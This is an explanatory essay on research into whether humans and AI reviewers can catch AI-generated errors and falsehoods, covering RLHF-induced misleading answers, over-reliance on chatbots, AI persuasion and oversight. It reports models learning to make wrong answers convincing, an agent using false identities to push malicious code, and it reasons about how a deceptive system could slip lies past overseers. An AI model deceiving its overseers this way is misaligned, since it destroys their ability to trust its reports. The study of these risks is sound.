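Developers also use people's judgments of AI answers to train new versions of a model, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, because asking a person about every answer would be too slow and expensive. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

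This procedure rewards correct answers only to the extent that people approve them more often than wrong ones. Suppose that a model is right with probability p, and that raters approve a share H of its right answers and a share F of its wrong ones. Then

average approval = pH + (1 − p)F

Training can raise approval by making the model right more often, which increases p, or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which increases F. In an invented example, a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so average approval is 60%. If the model learns to be right 60% of the time, approval rises to 64%. If instead it is still right half the time but raters start to approve 50% of its wrong answers, approval rises to 65%.

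If raters approve right answers at rate H and wrong answers at rate F, each wrong answer that becomes right adds H − F to the expected approval. The better raters are at telling right answers from wrong ones, the more training rewards being right. If they can't tell at all, H equals F, and training rewards only the appearance of being right.

### Approval before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder to catch. They trained small models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks and asked people to judge output from before and after the training.

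The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, hired through the freelance site Upwork, were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. They saw the passage, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to pick the right answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and would take roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed.

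For the second task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a set of difficult coding exercises. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were checking.

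| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | All outputs misjudged, before and after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | 14.3 points |

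Wen and colleagues summarise the first and last rows as increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the approval of wrong outputs, but these are percentage points. Relative to the starting rates, evaluators approved wrong outputs about 60% more often. The researchers calculated the rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which problems it failed do not distort the comparison. The share of correct outputs hardly changed.

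The evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. Their approval of programs rose by 14.3 points and their mistakes by 14.4. Approving more right programs would have reduced mistakes, while approving more wrong ones would have added to them, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. In the first row, mistakes rose by much more than approval, so evaluators also rejected more right answers than before. They misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

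Nine of the ten students and more than 70% of the other evaluators made more mistakes after the training, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The students also spent slightly longer on each program, 558 seconds instead of 540, so they weren't trying less hard. The imperfect reward was probably responsible for the change, because when the researchers trained the models on actual correctness, the models improved at the tasks and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

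### Problems with the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in how the researchers had set up that reward. The training program cut each QuALITY story to about 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) before passing it to the language model. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the story.

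Under these conditions, the language model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one. H and F were almost certain to be equal, so training could reward little except convincing arguments.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version of the experiment that used general chatbot ratings. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story.

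The later study did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether people would have found the remaining errors more convincing. Even if evaluators had approved 70% of those errors, as in the original study, about 20% of all answers would have been both wrong and approved, compared with about 24% before training. Evaluators can therefore approve fewer errors overall, even when the errors are more convincing, if the model makes fewer of them.

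In a reply published with the critique on the forum LessWrong, the original researchers say that shortened inputs are common in training and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper did not mention it and presented the training as standard practice. The QuALITY result is therefore good evidence about training in which nobody can check the answer, but poor evidence about training in which raters have the relevant material.

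The programming result is more reliable. The training program cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect there. The result still comes from ten students, and the reward involved no human ratings. The model scored a point if its program passed the two easiest tests, which the researchers chose to imitate the few simple tests people usually write.

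The critics do accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. In another experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that more than 80% of a model's answers received a perfect satisfaction rating after RLHF, a 48% increase, but the answers also contained more unverified claims, empty rhetoric and other misleading language. This shows that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls, though the experiment didn't measure whether anyone believed the claims. Nobody seems to have repeated Wen's comparison using human evaluators and a newer model.

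### Explanations and sources

Later experiments have instead given people right and wrong answers from newer models and recorded which ones they accepted. These experiments show how people respond to an AI's errors, but not how often the AI makes them.

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each. They chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot test, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer that ChatGPT had written in advance but that was presented as coming from an AI system called "Theta". Half of the answers were right. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

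| What came with the AI's answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Participants given only sources still accepted 68.2% of the wrong answers and 73.4% of the right ones, a d′ of only about 0.15, where 0 means they couldn't tell the two apart. Without sources or explanations, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, presumably because the researchers had chosen questions on which people's first guess is usually wrong.

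Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. More careful participants may have been more likely to click, so the links themselves may have helped less than this difference suggests.

Many participants also missed errors they could have caught without a source. According to one explanation, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. Participants accepted 69.7% of the answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

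### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

Anyone with enough patience can check an AI's answer to a puzzle, because no sources are needed. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the solver has to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five minutes.

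In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o if they wished. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer on some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short justification. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

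Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. This much-quoted figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot was right half the time, access to it would still have raised average accuracy to about 51%. On these figures, the chatbot would have done more good than harm as long as it was right on at least 36% of the puzzles. Relying on it could therefore be sensible on average, even though participants caught few of its errors.

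In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% when the chatbot was available, but hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it). Having more time apparently did not lead people to question the chatbot once they had asked it.

In the third experiment, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, but money alone helped little in another study. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*,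 a chatbot that was usually wrong reduced participants' accuracy from 27% to 9%, and paying them for accuracy raised it only to 16%. Feedback probably helped more, since it showed people that the chatbot was unreliable. People who check an AI's answers rarely get such feedback, because there would be little need to check if someone already knew the right answers.

### Showing people the evidence

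Nave describes a good AI system as one that helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for a form of help that meets this standard. They asked online workers to check sentences written by Gemini. The workers could search the web, and some also had a second AI system that searched for evidence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

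On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 280 sentences the checker was least certain about, where workers without its help were right 69.3% of the time and the checker only 60.5%.

Showing workers the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, raised their accuracy to 73.3%. When the checker's hidden verdict was right, the workers' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did not lower it. Workers who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did better still when the checker was right, at 84–86%, but significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

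Accuracy rose most when the researchers accepted the AI checker's verdict if it was confident and otherwise used the majority vote of several people who had seen its evidence. This method was right 91.3% of the time and made over a quarter fewer errors than the checker alone. It depends on the checker being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, as it was here.

In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate than working alone. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. Spending longer on each sentence may also have helped, since workers completed about 13 sentences an hour in the later round, down from 25 in the first. Either explanation is encouraging because employers can provide both practice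 and time.

Another approach is to mark the doubtful parts of an answer. Unlike an overall confidence score, this shows people what to check. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people chose between cars using a search tool based on GPT-3.5. The tool tended to wrongly give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, and people relied on such errors. In a second experiment, colour-coding the figures that were more likely to be wrong made people substantially more likely to notice the errors.

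### Overseers and readers of misinformation

Subject knowledge helped Spitale's readers more than it could help most of these evaluators, because the readers were already familiar with the topics of the tweets. Wen's students had ten minutes, programming experience and a way to run the code, yet even before the training they approved 30% of the wrong programs. Experience teaches a programmer how to check a program, but she still has to check it. Overseers often have to check answers too, since people tend to ask an AI about things they don't already know.

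Overseers usually have better access to evidence than participants in misinformation studies. The readers who missed the invented details in ChatGPT's news stories were not allowed to look anything up, so better evidence would have helped them. Kim's participants had relevant sources one click away but needed a reason to look at them, since most of their failures came from not using them.

Participants in all these experiments had little to lose by making a mistake. Most participants in misinformation studies lost nothing by believing a false story, and Wen's evaluators lost $1.50 for misjudging an answer to a reading question. A doctor who signs a letter with the wrong dose has far more to lose, so she may check more carefully than any of them did.

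Checking also takes time. Kim's participants spent about a minute longer on a question when they opened a source. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and opening a source raises the chance of catching an error by 13 percentage points, someone would have to check about 155 answers to catch one more error. That would take nearly three hours, which may be worthwhile for drug doses but hardly for trivia.

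## What fluent falsehood adds to an AI's capacity to mislead its overseers

Checking takes so long that overseers accept many of a system's statements without testing them. A system that could make its false statements as believable as its true ones might therefore mislead its overseers, even if they were better than it at most other tasks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence".

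The argument runs as follows:

1. Overseers rely partly on text that the system itself writes.
2. Systems can write falsehoods that readers accept.
3. Models acquired this skill while they were still far below people in most other respects.
4. A system could therefore mislead its overseers before it surpasses them generally.

The conclusion is only that this could happen. Most of the evidence comes from people who were not overseeing anything, so it matters how well each premise holds under an overseer's working conditions.

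### What overseers take from the text

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to change a large program. The system edits forty files and writes a one-page summary. She reads the summary and opens only the three files it describes as delicate. If the summary wrongly describes a faulty change to the login page as cosmetic, she is unlikely to look for the fault, even though it is visible in the code.

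The overseer has better evidence than the summary. She can run tests, compare the old files with the new ones, and read an automatic log of what the system did. How well the summary is written doesn't affect whether a test passes, so an overseer who used only such evidence would have little to fear from fluent prose.

Few overseers can work that way, because reading all forty files might take the programmer longer than making the change herself. Tests also have gaps. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could run the programs they were judging, but still approved more of the wrong ones after training made small models more convincing. The summary also influences which tests the programmer thinks to run.

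Overseers depend on an AI's text more in some jobs than in others. A programmer can at least test a program the AI wrote. A manager who asks for a summary of a thousand customer complaints to avoid reading them must either trust the summary or go back to the complaints.

### When the overseer knows the author

Overseers know that an AI wrote the report they are reading, so people's inability to recognize AI-written text matters mainly when a system poses as a person. If the AI also sent a programmer a message in a colleague's name, saying that he had tested the login page, she would treat it as evidence separate from the AI's report, although the AI wrote both.

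The results on credibility apply better to overseers, because a false claim can be convincing even when people know an AI wrote it. In the labelling experiments described earlier, people who knew an AI had written a message were about as persuaded by it as people who didn't.

### A modest lead over human liars

Readers believed slightly more of the false tweets written by GPT-3 than of those written by people. In a study by Goldstein and colleagues, GPT-3's propaganda was slightly less persuasive than the original propaganda. Readers in both experiments got no warning that the writer might be trying to mislead them about a question they had to answer correctly.

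In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues studied a situation closer to an overseer's. They rewarded 888 people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, while 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

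| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers followed advice towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Quiz takers followed advice towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Response bias, c | −0.55 | −0.33 |

The last two rows come from the standard formulas applied to the averages, with "followed the advice" counted as the positive response. Quiz takers' prior knowledge accounts for part of the d′.

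Claude misled quiz takers ten percentage points more often than paid human liars did. But quiz takers could tell Claude's good advice from its bad advice almost as well as they could a human's. Most of Claude's advantage came from people being more willing to follow its advice, whether good or bad. GPT-3's tweets and GPT-4o's news items had a similar effect.

Claude's influence also weakened over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. This is encouraging for overseers, who may work with the same system for months. But about half of Claude's advice was wrong, so quiz takers had many chances to become suspicious. An overseer would have far fewer if her system misled her in one report out of a hundred.

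Human employees also mislead their supervisors, and employers use audits, receipts and second signatures because they can't rely on recognising a lie when they read one. An AI that lied only as well as a person would therefore still be a problem wherever an employer had removed those protections to save time.

### Out-persuading experts

The persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online workers. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants to compare AI systems with human persuaders chosen for their skill. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

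The experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later gave 43 of them about eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

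| Persuader | Average rise in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, while conversations with professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, raised it by 7 pence.

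The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims closely tracked the change in opinion (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The number of accurate claims tracked it less well (0.75). The limit changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

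An employer could limit the length of an AI's reports in the same way, although much of the system's value may come from how much it produces. Without a limit, checking quickly becomes impractical. Kim's participants spent about an extra minute when they opened a source. At that rate, checking 37 claims would take more than half an hour, while the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that a partner had "lied or made things up" barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

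Hackenburg and colleagues say that an AI system with the wrong aims might persuade people, including those who audit AI systems. But their participants differed from auditors. They discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree, so a change of opinion doesn't mean that anyone misled them. Nobody had asked them to look for errors, and they had little to lose by changing their minds. Knowing more about the issue reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders, but only from 7.0 to 5.4 points.

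The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, but an overseer would know. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the AI's advantage evidently didn't come from seeming human. Participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human-like than the fast one, by 7.5 points out of 100, but it was less persuasive.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This fading would protect a voter whose election is months away, but it would do little for an overseer, who acts on what she believes when she approves the work.

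### How early the skill appeared

GPT-3 is the best evidence that a model can write believable falsehoods while being weak in other ways. Readers accepted its false tweets at least as readily as false tweets written by people, yet GPT-3 was worse than those readers at judging which of the same tweets were true. Evaluators also accepted most of the wrong answers that Wen's models gave to reading questions after training, even though those models had only about 7 billion parameters.

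This shows that weak models could write falsehoods about as believable as those of ordinary people. AI systems did not out-persuade experts until much later. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and that a system built for debating could not match professional debaters. The AI persuaders in their own experiments were leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are much harder to describe as far below people in most respects. Altman's prediction may still turn out to be right, but the gap between expert-level persuasion and broad ability looks smaller than it does from GPT-3's tweets alone.

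To mislead a careful overseer, a system may also need more than believable sentences. It might have to work out which records she will read, notice when it is being tested, and remember what it has already told her. If so, a system that does all of this well enough may not be far behind her in general ability. A much weaker system might mislead a hurried overseer who reads only the summary.

### Falsehoods on request

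In nearly all these experiments, researchers told the model what to argue for or asked it for a falsehood. The results therefore show that a model can write convincing false text on request, but not that it would deceive anyone without being told to.

An AI may mislead its overseers without having a motive in the ordinary sense, because training on human approval can also reward convincing errors. The models in Wen's study learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers without being told to mislead.

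At least one report also describes more elaborate deception that nobody requested. According to the *Incident Report* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026, an AI agent in a cybersecurity test used false identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent understood that the people it was dealing with were real.

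An AI that lies to an overseer may have to keep its story consistent under questioning, which a single false tweet doesn't require. The overseer can ask for details, repeat a question a day later, or put it to another copy of the model that hasn't seen the first answer, then compare the answers with each other and with the log. Participants in Hackenburg's experiments could also question their partner, but conversations typically lasted only about six exchanges, and participants weren't trying to expose falsehoods. None of these experiments measured how long a false account survives determined questioning.

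### How many false claims get through

An invented example shows how the overseer's reading combines with other checks. Suppose that independent checks, such as tests and searches of the records, catch 20% of a system's false claims, and that the overseer catches a share r by reading. If the claims missed by the checks are no harder to spot than the rest, then

share that gets through = (1 − 0.20) × (1 − r)

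The table uses three values of r from earlier experiments.

| Falsehoods that readers judged | Caught by reading | Get through both |
|---|---|---|
| People's false tweets | 92% | 6.4% |
| GPT-3's false tweets | 89% | 8.8% |
| ChatGPT's invented news | 9.6% | 72% |

Nobody measured these rates on overseers. The tweets dealt with familiar topics, while the readers of ChatGPT's news could not look anything up, and some of the news's main points were probably true.

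The comparison still helps to show that what readers already know matters far more than whether a person or a machine wrote the falsehood. Replacing people's falsehoods with GPT-3's raises the share that gets through by 2.4 percentage points, to 8.8%. Checks could cancel that increase by catching 42% of false claims instead of 20%. Moving from familiar topics to invented details raises the share to 72%, and checks would have to catch 90% of false claims to bring it back to 8.8%.

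The formula underestimates how many falsehoods get through if the same claims are hard for everyone to judge. If the checks caught only false claims that the overseer would have noticed anyway, 11% of GPT-3's falsehoods would get through instead of 8.8%.

A deception that needs several false claims is much harder to sustain. Suppose it depends on five, and fails if the overseer or the checks catch any one of them. All five would get through about five times in a million if each had an 8.8% chance of doing so, and about 20% of the time if each had a 72% chance. A system would therefore do best to tell few lies, about things the overseer can't check.

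The table leaves out the true claims that readers wrongly reject. The readers who rejected 89% of GPT-3's false tweets also rejected 16% of its true ones. If an overseer did the same and 50 of a system's 1,000 claims were false, she would reject about 45 false claims and 152 true ones. More than three-quarters of her objections would be mistaken, so she would probably come under pressure to object less.

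### AI systems as reviewers

A second model could read everything the first one writes, which no human overseer has time to do. But it would add little protection if it missed the same falsehoods as the overseer.

Chen and Shu tested GPT-4 on the same kinds of false political stories they gave their human raters. The last column shows its results when they asked it to reason before answering.

| | Human raters | GPT-4 | GPT-4, reasoning first |
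|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written false stories | 41% | 49% | 63% |
| ChatGPT rewrites | 24% | 35% | 54% |
| ChatGPT expansions | 21% | 22% | 42% |

GPT-4 caught more than the raters did, especially when it reasoned first, but like them it caught fewer of the polished versions. The test included no true stories, so for GPT-4, as for the raters, skill can't be separated from a readiness to answer "false". On ChatGPT's invented news, GPT-4 caught 10% and the older GPT-3.5 caught none. Even if GPT-4 had missed different articles from the human readers, adding it as a reviewer would have lowered the 72% in the example only to about 65%.

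These models are now old, but other work describes similar weaknesses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), researchers planted factual errors in answers and found that AI judges had more trouble as the errors became subtler. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, warns that AI detectors may fail when false text is fluent and resembles authentic writing. It adds that a model processes its instructions and the text under review as one stream of language, so someone writing a false text can include wording that distorts the verdict.

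A model may also doubt a claim and act on it anyway. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that could use simulated tools, for example to make payments or change a calendar. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it wrote the 196 false notices, each of which had a legitimate counterpart. A model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to do what the notice said. When models had rated a false notice at 3 or below, they still carried out the harmful action 27% to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

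Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash was the most cautious of the five models. It refused every false request for payments or passwords, but acted on 48% of false notices about schedules, places and procedures, although it had rated these only 1.7 on average. Models could not verify some of these notices, and the user had asked them to act on them. When users merely forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, the rate of harmful actions on distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%.

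Warning the models had the same drawback as warning people. A warning cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut correct responses to legitimate notices from 89% to 48%. Asking for a rating offered some protection by itself, since harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points without it.

Kanaan and colleagues tested assistants, but a reviewer's job is easier because it only has to give a verdict. Its operator can then set a fixed rule that blocks any action the reviewer rates as untrustworthy, so the outcome doesn't depend on a model acting on its own assessment. The verdicts did contain useful information, since three models rated credible news stories more than two points higher, on average, than false claims from fact-checking archives. Two of these models were much worse at separating genuine information from AI-generated stories. But this is weak evidence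 about their ability to spot falsehoods, because an audit of 150 of the generated stories found none that was verifiably false.

Reviewers can do better when they have something to check the text against. The AI checker in Google DeepMind's experiment, which searched the web for evidence, was more accurate than individual workers. In the programmer's case, a reviewer that read only the summary would know no more about the code than she does, but one that ran the login page would catch the fault, however well the summary described the page.
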